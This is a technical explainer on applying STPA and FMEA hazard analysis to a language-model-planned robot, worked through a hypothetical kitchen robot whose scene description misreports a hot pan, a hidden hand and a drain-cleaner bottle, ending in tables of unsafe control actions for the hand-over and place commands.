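# Hazard analysis of the link between robot perception and a language planner, using STPA and FMEA

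## Background: robots that plan in language, and two ways to analyse hazards

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to look for ways a system could cause harm, ideally while the design can still change. They have long applied it to aircraft, chemical plants and industrial machinery, but robots that plan with a language model are a newer subject. Such a robot receives an instruction in ordinary words. Other software produces a written description of the surroundings from camera images, and the language model uses that description to work out the steps. If the description is wrong, the robot can hurt someone by carrying out a plan that would otherwise have been sensible.

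Two established methods of hazard analysis, both older than language-model robots, are relevant to this problem. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation and works backwards to their causes. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) identifies the ways individual parts can go wrong and traces the effects of each.

### From an instruction to a movement

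*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes how robot builders have traditionally divided their software into separate modules for perception, planning and control. Some then added large language models at the planning stage. SayCan, an early example, used one as a high-level planner, and Code as Policies used one to write robot programs. A vision-language-action model instead maps images and instructions directly to motion, so an analyst has no separate scene description to inspect. Li and colleagues see this design becoming dominant for general-purpose robots.

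A hypothetical modular kitchen robot has a single arm on a wheeled base and works in a private home. The resident says, "Bring me the mug." Colour and depth cameras record the counter, and joint sensors measure the arm's posture. Perception software, consisting of neural networks trained on labelled images, detects the objects and estimates what each one is, where it is and what state it is in. The software produces the scene description, a list of objects with their positions, states and relations, in which each entry has a confidence value and a time. One entry might read "mug, on the counter, left of the kettle, empty, confidence 0.93, 10:14:07".

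The language planner takes the instruction and the scene description and returns a sequence of skills, which are named actions such as pick, place and hand over. Here the sequence is to pick the mug, then hand it over. Each skill has its own program, which turns the name and the object's coordinates into a path for the arm. A motion controller drives the joints along that path and corrects small errors many times a second.

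The planner in this robot receives no images, so it relies on the scene description alone. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement. Before the system generates a plan, a language model checks four inputs for hazards: the command, a scene description (layout, objects, spatial relationships), a profile of the user and a statement of what the robot can do. Only the scene description covers the room, and an error in it reaches both the hazard check and the plan.

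### A harmful plan without a broken part

Suppose the resident poured boiling water into the mug a minute before asking for it. The mug is opaque and the cameras view it from the side, so no image shows the water. The perception system records the mug as empty. The planner then calls pick and hand over. The arm carries the mug at the speed and tilt its designers allow for empty crockery, and the water spills over the resident's hand.

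Every part worked as built. The cameras delivered sharp images. The perception network had passed its acceptance test, which required it to identify the state of, say, 95 per cent of containers correctly, and this mug was among the other 5 per cent. The plan was correct for an empty mug, and the arm followed its path. Replacing all these parts with identical new ones would not have prevented the scald.

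Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls an event of this kind a component interaction accident, in which every component meets its own requirements and the harm arises from how the components interact. In a component failure accident, a component fails, meaning that it cannot perform its intended function as defined by its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

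Leveson's standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. During the descent, the landing legs unfolded as planned, and the movement produced brief signals in the touchdown sensors, which was normal. The onboard software followed its requirements, treated the signals as evidence of landing, and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) add that the requirements did not mention these signals, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. Its engineers had started it early to even out the processor load.

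Which of the two kinds an accident belongs to depends on the specification. If the kitchen robot's specification had required perception never to record a full mug as empty, the same error would count as a failure. Requirements for learned perception are more often rates over a test set, so a single wrong description tends to fall within specification.

### Losses, hazards and safety functions

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, which can include injury, property damage, pollution or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. In their example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers may be unable to control. In the kitchen, a robot arm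 swinging an open mug of boiling water close to a person would be a hazard even if nothing spilled.

A hazard is a state of the whole system, distinct from its causes inside the system. Machine learning makes this distinction easy to blur. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software built on machine learning, gives faulty information from the software as an example of a hazard. That suits a product whose output is information. In a robot, the information is an intermediate result, so a wrong scene description is a cause, and the hazard is the physical state it can lead to.

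A safety function is one whose failure immediately raises the risk of injury. A typical example is a protective stop, which halts the robot's arm when continuing would endanger someone. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of stops on MammoBot, a two-armed research robot that supports patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays. The patient or the radiographer can halt the arms by voice, and separate hardware emergency stops cut off the actuators.

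The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. A high grade does not by itself show that the designers chose the right trigger. A comparable safety function on aircraft is the interlock that keeps the thrust reversers, which slow the plane after touchdown, from opening in the air. It relies on signs of landing such as weight on the wheels. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The weight switches did not activate, so the reversers stayed shut. The pilots, expecting them to open as usual, applied high engine power to stop sooner, and the aircraft accelerated forwards and hit a highway embankment.

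### STPA: accidents as inadequate control

Leveson says she became discouraged around 2000 because engineers were diligently performing safety analyses that had little visible effect on accidents, using techniques that had barely changed since the days of analogue hardware. She responded by developing a new accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and STPA is the hazard analysis method based on it.

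An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. In the older model, an accident is a chain of events, each causing the next. For example, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts. STAMP keeps such chains as a special case but treats safety as a control problem. A loss occurs because something that should have kept the system within safe limits, such as a valve, a program, a supervisor or a regulator, did not do so.

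In engineering, a controller issues commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses that feedback to update its process model, the stored picture of the process on which it bases its next command. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes this model as the controller's "beliefs", a term that covers software as well as people and does not imply an inner life. On the Mars lander, the leg signals produced the belief that the craft was on the ground, which led to the command to shut down the engines. In the kitchen robot, the scene description supplies the belief that the mug is empty. Thomas stresses that accidents can be traced this way whether or not a component failed.

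The method has four steps:

1. The analysts define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of which controllers command which processes and what feedback comes back.
3. They examine each command for unsafe control actions (UCAs), meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a given context because the controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them or applies them for the wrong duration.
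4. They work out loss scenarios, the causes that could lead to an unsafe control action or make the system carry out a safe command wrongly.

### FMEA: from the part upwards

FMEA is about half a century older than STPA. IEEE's topic page *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* traces it to the US military in the 1940s and to a 1949 procedure, MIL-P-1629. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) credits NASA instead. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) also dates the method to 1949, but notes that both the year and the originating organisation vary from author to author. The most influential version is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), or MIL-STD-1629A. The standard is no longer in force, but current worksheets still resemble the one it set out.

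FMEA was originally concerned with reliability. An analyst lists the items that make up a system and identifies the ways each could fail to do what it should, which are called failure modes. The analyst then traces the effect of each failure mode from the item to the assembly that contains it and on to the whole system. The Department of Defense also allowed a functional variant, usually run from the top down, for designs whose hardware parts cannot yet be listed. Each line of the analysis assumes a single failure, but the analyst adds a second where the first would go unnoticed. The 1980 standard excluded software, although engineers have since extended the method to it.

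The worksheet of 1980 has the following columns.

| Column | What the analyst enters |
|---|---|
| Identification number | A reference that ties the line to the system's block diagram |
| Item or function | The name of the part or function under study |
| Function | What it does, including its relation to neighbouring items |
| Failure modes and causes | Each way it could fail, with the probable causes |
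| Mission phase or operational mode | The stage of use in which the failure occurs |
| Failure effects | Consequences for the item, for the next level up and for the whole system |
| Failure detection method | How an operator would notice |
| Compensating provisions | Design features or operator actions that limit the effect |
| Severity class | The worst potential consequence, from I (catastrophic) to IV (minor) |
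| Remarks | Design recommendations and other notes |

Many later worksheets include numerical ratings for severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how likely existing controls are to catch it). Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number, which IEEE says helps engineers decide where to direct their effort first.

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) applied FMEA to a vehicle camera in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. They divided the camera into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, and listed how each could fail: condensation on the lens, dead pixels in the sensor, no noise reduction in the processor. Every failure caused the camera to output either an altered image or no image. They lacked the reference data to assign credible risk ratings, so they ran six object detectors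 on artificially degraded images and measured how far performance fell.

### Where the two methods part

FMEA starts from a part that does not behave as it should. An FMEA of the kitchen robot's camera would therefore miss the boiling water, because the image of the mug had no defect. STPA instead starts from a command that is unsafe in its context, such as handing over a mug, which is harmless when the mug is empty but dangerous when it holds boiling water. The analyst then asks what could lead the planner to give the command when it is dangerous.

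FMEA and STPA have similar prompts about timing. Under the 1980 standard, FMEA analysts consider premature operation and failure to start or stop at the prescribed time, while STPA analysts consider commands that come too early or last too long. However, the FMEA prompts are defined relative to what the design prescribes, whereas STPA also allows for the prescribed behaviour itself being dangerous, as it was on the Mars lander.

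Leveson and Thomas report that, in many comparisons, STPA found every causal scenario that the traditional methods found and many more, in much less time. They developed the method themselves, and a small independent experiment supports their claim only in part. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance using STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which traces a known accident back through combinations of failures. STPA yielded more distinct software safety requirements than FMEA but took these beginners longer. The students found the methods about equally easy to use. Counting requirements is a rough measure because a trivial requirement counts as much as one that prevents a death, and the difference in time may not hold for experienced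 teams.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) follows Leveson in holding that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, and it assigns broken components to FMEA and fault trees. FMEA is still useful for two reasons. Parts do fail, as when a lens fogs or a pixel dies, and an item-by-item list makes it harder to overlook one. FMEA also rates how often a cause arises and how many errors the existing checks catch, while STPA has no step for estimating either.

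In the MammoBot project, Stefanakos and colleagues used two methods for similar reasons. They looked for technical and procedural deviations with SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which applies guide words such as "omission", "late" and "value" to the flow of information. They used STPA to find unsafe commands arising from people's interaction with the robot. Many of the hazards they found came from mistimed or premature actions and from misread system state, not from component failures. Because SHARD is not FMEA, their experience supports pairing STPA with a deviation-based method but does not show which one to choose.

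In a robot that plans from a description of the scene, STPA and FMEA can naturally be combined at that description. STPA can identify the false assumptions about the scene that would make a command dangerous. An analyst can then enter and rate each one in an FMEA worksheet as a failure mode of the description, even where perception has stayed within its specification.

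## Defining the losses and drawing the control structure

From here on, the worked example is an invented robot in an office's staff kitchen. It has the same build as the robot that fetched the mug, including a language planner that receives no images. An employee tells the robot to clear the counter. The planner can call six skills: go to, pick, place, hand over, pour, and switch appliance on.

Each entry in the scene description has six fields: class (what the object is), position, state (such as hot or full), relations (such as "behind the box"), confidence (from 0 to 1) and timestamp.

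*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a real robot at Imperial College London that works in much the same way. A detector and a depth camera locate the objects on a table. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then receives the objects' identifiers and classes and the robot's state, and it can act only through named tools such as pick, pour and place. The robot succeeded in 72.5 per cent of trials across four pouring tasks, with ten trials per task.

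In the staff kitchen, perception makes three errors on the same morning.

| What is on the counter | What the scene description contains | Where the error lies |
|---|---|---|
| A pan that a colleague took off the hob two minutes ago | "pan, by the sink, cold, confidence 0.91" | State |
| A colleague's hand behind a cereal box, reaching for a plug | An entry for the box and none for the hand | Missing entry |
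| A bottle of drain cleaner with its label to the wall | "dish soap, beside the tap, full, confidence 0.88" | Class |

A rule that discards entries below a confidence of 0.8 would keep the entries for the pan and the bottle. It could not detect the missing entry for the hand, because there would be no confidence value to test.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas derive losses from the stakeholders. The analysts ask who has a stake in the system and what each of them values, then turn each value into a loss. For the kitchen robot, the employees and their employer would probably agree on three:

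- L-1: A person suffers an injury, including burns and poisoning.
- L-2: The kitchen or the building suffers damage, including fire.
- L-3: The counter stays uncleared.

L-3 looks trivial beside the other two. Without it, however, the analysis would find no fault with a robot that stood still all day.

Leveson and Thomas write each hazard as the system, an unsafe condition, and a link to the losses. They advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analyst inverts the unsafe condition to get a safety constraint.

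| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| H-1: The robot moves close to a person's body with enough speed or force to injure [L-1] | SC-1: Close to a person's body, the robot must keep its speed and force below the injury limit |
| H-2: The robot brings or leaves a burning-hot object within a person's reach, or against something that melts or burns [L-1, L-2] | SC-2: The robot must keep burning-hot objects out of people's reach and away from such materials |
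| H-3: The robot puts a harmful chemical where people expect food, drink or soap, or mixes it with an incompatible one [L-1] | SC-3: The robot must keep harmful chemicals apart from food, drink, soap and each other |
| H-4: The robot starts an appliance whose contents or surroundings make it dangerous [L-1, L-2] | SC-4: The robot must start an appliance only when its contents and surroundings are suitable |
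| H-5: The robot cannot continue clearing the counter [L-3] | SC-5: The robot must remain able to continue its task |

A constraint can also state what the system must do once a hazard exists. SC-6, for example, could require that if the robot presses against a person, the system detects the contact and releases the pressure in time to prevent injury. The force limit and the release time can be marked "TBD" (to be determined) at this stage, as Leveson and Thomas do.

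None of the three errors corresponds to H-4, but such an error could occur in a task from *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous household tasks for robots driven by language models. In that task, the robot is told to "turn on the microwave" while a cat is inside it.

None of the hazard definitions refers to perception, because a wrong description is only one possible cause. Errors in describing the pan, the hidden hand and the drain cleaner can lead to H-2, H-1 and H-3 respectively, but the planner might also receive the correct description "pan, hot" and still have the robot hand the pan over. Defining the hazard as "perception reports a hot pan as cold" would exclude that case.

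*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds to the record of each hazard who or what it affects, what triggers it, how severe it could be, and which observable signals accompany it. For H-2 the obvious signal is surface temperature. The kitchen robot has no sensor for it, so the word "cold" in the scene description is a guess from appearance.

### Who commands whom

In an STPA control structure, commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards, so a box's height on the page shows its authority. A box in the middle both issues and receives commands. The language planner, for example, controls the skills and takes instructions from the employee.

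| Controller | Commands it issues | Feedback it receives | Beliefs it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Instructions, a spoken request to stop | What the employee sees and hears, messages from the robot | What is on the counter and what the robot has registered |
| Language planner | The six skills, each with an object or place | The scene description, a success or failure message after each skill | The contents of the scene description and the steps completed so far |
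| Skill programs | Paths for the arm and base, opening and closing of the gripper | Object positions from the scene description, progress reports from the motion controller | Where the target is and which space is free |
| Motion controller | Movements of the joints and wheels | Joint angles and speeds, wheel rotation | The robot's posture and speed |

The physical process is at the bottom and consists of the arm, the base and the objects they move. The colleague behind the cereal box is not a controller in this loop, because she has given the robot no instruction and may not know that it is working.

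The same error can occur at two levels. The planner lacks an entry for the hand, and so does the skill program that plans a path around known objects. This can happen in Hong and colleagues' robot because its software checks each path for collisions against a three-dimensional model of the scene, built from the same camera data that informs the language model. In a test of moving fruit into a bowl, nine of ten trials succeeded. In the tenth, the system misjudged a position near the edge of the camera's view, and the arm hit something as it approached. The path had passed the collision check because the scene model contained the same error.

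The planner's record of the scene can change without new input from perception. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a language model edits the stored scene during the task, for instance by changing an apple's location after the robot places it in a box. If the apple then rolled out, the record would stay wrong until a camera corrected it. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates feedback on the state of the world from a verdict on the last action. The verdict is needed because a closed gripper may hold the cup, its rim or nothing. The system refreshes a summary of the scene before every decision and runs an evaluator after every manipulation. The kitchen diagram needs both kinds of feedback too, because a skill program can report "done" at the end of its path without confirming that the pan is where it should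 be.

Leveson and Thomas recommend working out the necessary feedback from each controller's responsibilities. The analyst asks what the controller must do to uphold a constraint, what it must believe to do that, and what information would keep that belief accurate. Under SC-2, the planner must not hand over a hot pan, so it needs a belief about the pan's temperature and a measurement to keep that belief accurate. Under SC-1, the planner must not send the gripper into a space that contains a hand, so it needs information about which spaces the cameras have shown to be empty. The scene description lists objects but has no field for unseen space, so the planner cannot distinguish an empty space from one outside the cameras' view. The analyst finds both the missing temperature measurement and the missing field for unseen space before examining any commands.

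### Perception as feedback or as a controller

In the table, the scene description is feedback. An analyst could instead treat perception as a controller and each scene update as a command, and this choice affects most of the later analysis.

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) expresses the feedback view mathematically. The world is in a true state *s*, and the sensors deliver an observation *o*. A perception function *f* turns the observation into an estimate, *ŝ* = *f*(*o*), and the controller *g* chooses a command from that estimate, *u* = *g*(*ŝ*). In the kitchen, *s* includes a hot pan, *o* is an image of it, *ŝ* describes the pan as cold, and *u* is the command to hand the pan over. In the paper's running example, a motor must keep a pendulum upright using camera images. The controller meets the safety requirement when perception is perfect, so any violation must come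 from the difference between *s* and *ŝ*.

*Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes the opposite view for autonomous vehicles. It treats an object detector as an agent whose actions are the bounding boxes and class labels it outputs, and trains it with rewards for safety as well as accuracy. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), which uses STPA, also lists perception as a controller, with "World State Update" as its command.

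Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence. A controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, and it usually supervises and has authority over whatever it commands. For example, a high temperature reading may cause a computer to switch on a fan, but the sensor does not control the computer. By this test, the kitchen robot's perception provides feedback, because it has no goal concerning the counter and no authority over the planner.

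Modelling perception as feedback keeps the analyst focused on the command that causes harm. The analyst writes "hand over the pan while it is hot" and then looks for every way that command could arise, including a poor plan based on a correct description. The drawback is that the analyst doesn't examine how the perception software determines what to report until the fourth step. The software applies a threshold for reporting an object, selects one label over another and drops objects that have left the camera's view. An analyst in a hurry may write only "incorrect feedback" without identifying which of these operations caused it.

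If the analyst treats perception as a controller, those choices come up a step earlier. The analyst can ask what happens when the software withholds a scene update, sends a wrong one or sends it late, and can turn the answers directly into requirements for the perception team. But a scene update harms nobody until something acts on it, so each line must also specify what the planner would do next. For example, reporting the pan as cold is harmless if the robot leaves the pan alone. The analyst can also easily blame perception for everything and never ask whether the planner should have checked with the employee before handing over a pan that stood near the hob.

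According to Leveson and Thomas, mistakes about which component controls which usually have little effect on the results. An analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will miss it in the third step, but should find the same scenarios when considering missing and delayed feedback in the fourth, provided that step is thorough. The kitchen analysis therefore models perception as feedback, but gives it its own box on the path to the planner and labels the outgoing arrow with the six fields. The analyst can then examine the fields one by one and use the same list for FMEA.

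Some robots also need an arrow from the planner to perception. When an instruction is ambiguous, Hong and colleagues' planner can query perception or ask the user which of two cups to fill. A request for a new look is a command, which makes perception a process that the planner controls. The instruction "Clear the counter" does not have that kind of ambiguity, and a confident entry for dish soap would give the planner no reason to ask.

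### Robots without a scene description

The kitchen robot's planner chooses from a set of ready-made skills, so it is not a vision-language-action model as *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines the term. In a robot that does use such a model, according to *VoxelSBFL* (2026), the network receives camera images, the robot's posture and the user's instruction, and outputs short sequences of movement commands. Low-level control translates these commands into joint movements. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) gives a maximum sequence length of 50 actions for π0, a well-known model.

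If such a network controlled the kitchen robot and the robot handed someone the hot pan, there would be no line of text wrongly describing the pan as "cold". The network might have represented the temperature incorrectly or not represented it at all.

The simplest way to model this robot is to draw the whole network as one controller. The losses, hazards and constraints stay the same, and the analyst can still list the movements that would be dangerous in each situation. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, used this approach before a 2023 flight test in which neural networks flew a large uncrewed aircraft. They assumed that the network could do anything at any time and asked whether the protections around it would be adequate. The aircraft's software limited the size of each command from the network but did not block dangerous combinations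 of commands or a growing oscillation. They also found that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing, and that an "autonomy mode" indicator could be on when the network was not in control.

All these findings concern the network's surroundings, where engineers could add a limit or a display. The approach does little to explain why the network would issue a bad command. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, object to the single box for that reason. They extend STPA by dividing the driving model into modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, and by expanding the control structure to cover five stages of the system's life: information gathering, data preparation, closed-loop training, verification and deployment.

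Kou and colleagues' case study of a highway driving system lists 14 representative unsafe control actions, only three of which belong to deployment. In one of the others, the training environments omit high-contrast tunnel entrances and exits, and in another, a validator misses conflicting trajectories in dense traffic. Kou and colleagues argue that ordinary STPA would have missed most of the 14.

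That comparison overstates UniSTPA's advantage, because Kou and colleagues confine ordinary STPA to the operating phase. Leveson and Thomas count development processes and regulation among the things that control safety, so an analyst can add developers and their test procedures to an ordinary control structure. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) tried STPA on three kinds of machine learning, including generative models, and found that its main concepts and steps applied with a few adaptations. In practice, though, analysts seldom include development. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 studies and found only two that modelled development as well as operation. Two years before UniSTPA, their own method, DeepSTPA, extended the analysis to the machine-learning lifecycle and the inside of the model.

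The division into modules is harder to transfer to a kitchen robot. Kou and colleagues restrict their study to modular end-to-end models, whose parts train together but still exchange information through explicit interfaces. A single network that maps images to motion has no such interfaces. An analyst could draw a "perception" box inside it, but could not identify a signal leaving that box and check whether it encoded "cold". The boxes could still guide the analyst's questions. *SafeMind* separates task understanding, environment perception, plan generation and action generation, and an analyst could ask how an error in each would lead to handing over the hot pan, then treat the answers as hypotheses to test by experiment.

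For a vision-language-action model in the kitchen, it therefore makes sense to start by treating the model as one controller, make worst-case assumptions about its commands, and add the development stages as further control loops around it. Internal modules are worth drawing where engineers can observe what passes between them.

### Common mistakes

Most errors at this stage are errors of wording or omission, and they carry over into every later table.

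- Writing a component fault as a hazard. "The depth camera fails" is a cause. *Physical AI* counts stale state estimates and sensor failures among "operational hazards", which is a common usage elsewhere, but in STPA they belong in the fourth step.
- Using the word "unsafe" in a hazard. "The robot hands over objects unsafely" does not tell a designer what to prevent.
- Building a solution into a constraint. "The robot must have a thermal camera" rules out alternatives, such as treating every pan as hot.
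- Leaving out a feedback path, especially one to a person. If the robot announced "I am bringing you the cold pan", the employee who had just used the hob could correct it. Feedback can also be missing during a movement. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has no closed-loop feedback while it carries out a motion, so a hand that arrived after the collision check would go unnoticed.
- Reading an arrow as a guarantee. An arrow means that the design provides a way to send a command or a signal. The command may still go unexecuted, and the signal may be late or wrong.
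- Labelling arrows "status" or "scene data". A label such as "object temperature" prompts someone to ask which sensor supplies it.
- Copying the wiring diagram. Perception and the planner may run on the same computer, but they need separate boxes because one informs the other.

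## Listing the unsafe control actions

In the third step of STPA, the analyst takes each command in the control structure and looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. The kitchen robot's language planner has six commands, one for each skill. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller does not give it. The robot holds a hot pan beside a colleague, and the planner never calls "place".
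2. The controller gives it. The planner calls "hand over" while the robot is holding the hot pan.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order. The planner calls "hand over" before anyone has put out a hand.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long. This applies only to commands with a duration. If the planner itself started and ended the pouring, ending it late would flood the cup.

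Six commands and four ways make 24 combinations to consider. Some yield several unsafe control actions (UCAs) and others none.

A complete entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. An example is "The planner calls 'hand over' when the object is hot enough to burn [H-2]". The context is essential because handing things over is part of the robot's job, and a command that was always dangerous would be left out of the design. The analyst lists a UCA even if a safeguard against it already exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work.

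### Why the context is the true state of the scene

The context in an unsafe control action should give the actual condition that makes the command unsafe. On the morning of the three errors, the scene description listed the hot pan as cold. The unsafe control action is "The planner calls 'hand over' when the pan is hot." Leveson and Thomas treat it as a mistake to write "when it wrongly believes the pan is cold" instead. The wrong belief is a cause, and causes belong to the fourth step.

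The faulty wording leaves out other causes of the same burn. The planner might have no information about the temperature, or it might have the correct information and hand the pan over anyway.

Including the planner's false belief in an unsafe control action produces a useless constraint: "The planner must not call 'hand over' when it wrongly believes the pan is cold." No controller can follow that rule, because it cannot tell which of its beliefs are wrong. Designers can enforce "The planner must not hand over objects hot enough to burn" by adding a temperature sensor or having the planner treat every pan as hot, and a tester could check the result with a thermometer.

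The context of an unsafe control action can include other people's beliefs. If a colleague mistakes a bottle of drain cleaner for dish soap, that mistake is part of the planner's environment, and it makes handing them the bottle dangerous.

### Context tables

An analyst who relies on imagination alone will miss contexts. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) offers a more systematic procedure. The analyst picks a command, uses the hazards to identify the variables that affect its safety, lists each variable's possible values, and marks whether the command is hazardous under each combination of values.

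Thomas uses the automatic doors of a train as an example. The hazards are that the doors close on a person, that they open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and that people cannot get out in an emergency. For the command "open doors", these hazards give three variables with two values each, or eight combinations. Five rows cover all eight because some variables make no difference once others are fixed.

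| Train | Emergency | Position | Hazardous to open? | Hazardous to open too late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Yes, assuming passengers can escape into the next carriage | Yes, on the same assumption |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | No | No |

A second table covers the contexts in which *not* opening the doors is hazardous. It needs a fourth variable, whether a person is in the doorway.

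Both tables together can reveal contradictions. Thomas writes HP for "giving command CA in context C leads to hazard H" and HNP for "not giving it leads to hazard H". R means that the controller S is required to give the command. Safe behaviour then has to satisfy two conditions:

HP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬R(S, CA, C)

HNP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ R(S, CA, C)

If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, even for different hazards, no rule can satisfy both conditions. Software can detect such a conflict, but engineers have to resolve it by changing the design.

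Merging rows can hide a conflict. In Thomas's second table, one row covers a train stopped away from a platform with no emergency. It marks keeping the doors shut as safe whether or not a person is in the doorway. But closing the doors on a person is a hazard wherever the train is, and so is opening them away from a platform. If the row were split in two, the case with a person in the doorway would arguably be a conflict. An analyst should therefore write "any" only after considering each value it replaces.

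### "Hand over" in the kitchen

For "hand over", the kitchen's hazards suggest three variables: whether the object is burning hot (H-2), whether it is a harmful chemical that the recipient mistakes for something else (H-3), and whether any part of a person's body other than the receiving hand is in the arm's path (H-1).

| Burning hot | Chemical mistaken for something else | Body in the arm's path | Hazardous to hand over? |
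|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Yes [H-2] |
| No | Yes | Any | Yes [H-3] |
| No | No | Yes | Yes [H-1] |
| No | No | No | No |

The pan always has a temperature, even if the scene description omits it, so "unknown" is not one of the values. Each variable also creates a feedback requirement, because a planner without information on it cannot reliably avoid the dangerous rows.

The last row seems safe until the analyst considers timing. If the planner calls "hand over" before the recipient's hand is in place, the pan may fall on the recipient's foot. None of the five hazards covers this, because H-1 concerns the robot's own movement. A UCA that fits no hazard usually means that the hazard list is incomplete, so the analyst goes back to the first step and adds one:

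- H-6: The robot drops an object or turns a sharp edge towards a person [L-1, L-2].
- SC-7: The robot must keep hold of objects until they have other support, and keep sharp edges turned away from people.

The new hazard adds a further variable, the direction of any sharp edge, and with it another UCA.

### "Place" in the kitchen

"Place" takes a destination as well as an object. Suppose the robot can place objects on an open shelf, on a heat-proof stand by the hob with a guard that keeps hands away, or in a cupboard for cleaning chemicals with a compartment for each product. Three destinations and three yes-or-no variables give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, which fit into eight rows.

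| Body in the way | Burning hot | Harmful chemical | Destination | Hazardous to place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Any | Yes [H-1] |
| No | Yes | Any | Shelf or cupboard | Yes [H-2] |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stand | Yes [H-3] |
| No | Yes | No | Stand | No |
| No | No | Yes | Shelf or stand | Yes [H-3] |
| No | No | Yes | Cupboard | No |
| No | No | No | Cupboard | Yes [H-3] |
| No | No | No | Shelf or stand | No |

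A kettle full of hot descaler is a realistic example of the third row. The chemical must not stand by the hob, where people expect food, and the hot kettle must not go into the cupboard or onto the shelf, so placing it is hazardous at every destination. If a person is nearby, continuing to hold it is hazardous as well. No rule for "place" can resolve this conflict, which is the kind Thomas describes. Instead, the planner must prevent it one command earlier by not picking up a hot container of a harmful chemical, and should ask an employee to deal with it.

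The next table lists the UCAs for both commands with the constraint that follows from each.

| ID | Type | The planner... | Constraint: the planner must... |
|---|---|---|---|
| HO-1 | Given | calls "hand over" when the object is hot enough to burn [H-2] | not hand over objects hot enough to burn |
| HO-2 | Given | calls "hand over" when the object is a harmful chemical and the recipient expects food, drink or soap [H-3] | hand over a harmful chemical only to someone who knows what it is |
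| HO-3 | Given | calls "hand over" when someone's body, apart from the receiving hand, is in the arm's path [H-1] | hand over only along a path clear of people |
| HO-4 | Given | calls "hand over" when a sharp edge faces the recipient [H-6] | offer sharp objects handle first |
| HO-5 | Not given | does not call "hand over" when the robot holds something only its owner can put away, such as a phone [H-5] | offer such objects to their owner |
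| HO-6 | Mistimed | calls "hand over" before the recipient's hand is in place or after it has gone [H-6] | hand over only while the hand is in place |
| HO-7 | Wrong order | calls "hand over" before "pick" has secured the object [H-6] | wait until the gripper holds the object securely |
| P-1 | Given | calls "place" for a burning-hot object anywhere but on the stand [H-2] | put burning-hot objects only on the stand |
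| P-2 | Given | calls "place" for a harmful chemical anywhere but in the cupboard [H-3] | put harmful chemicals only in the cupboard |
| P-3 | Given | calls "place" for any other object with the chemicals cupboard as the destination [H-3] | keep everything else out of that cupboard |
| P-4 | Given | calls "place" when someone's body is at the destination or in the arm's path [H-1] | place only where both are clear of people |
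| P-5 | Given | calls "place" when the destination cannot support the object [H-6] | place only on a surface that will hold the object |
| P-6 | Not given | does not call "place" when the robot holds a burning-hot object within someone's reach [H-2] | put such an object down safely |
| P-7 | Mistimed | calls "place" more than TBD seconds after picking up a burning-hot object [H-2] | put it down within TBD seconds |
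| P-8 | Wrong order | calls "place" for a hot pan before moving a tea towel off the stand [H-2] | clear the stand first |

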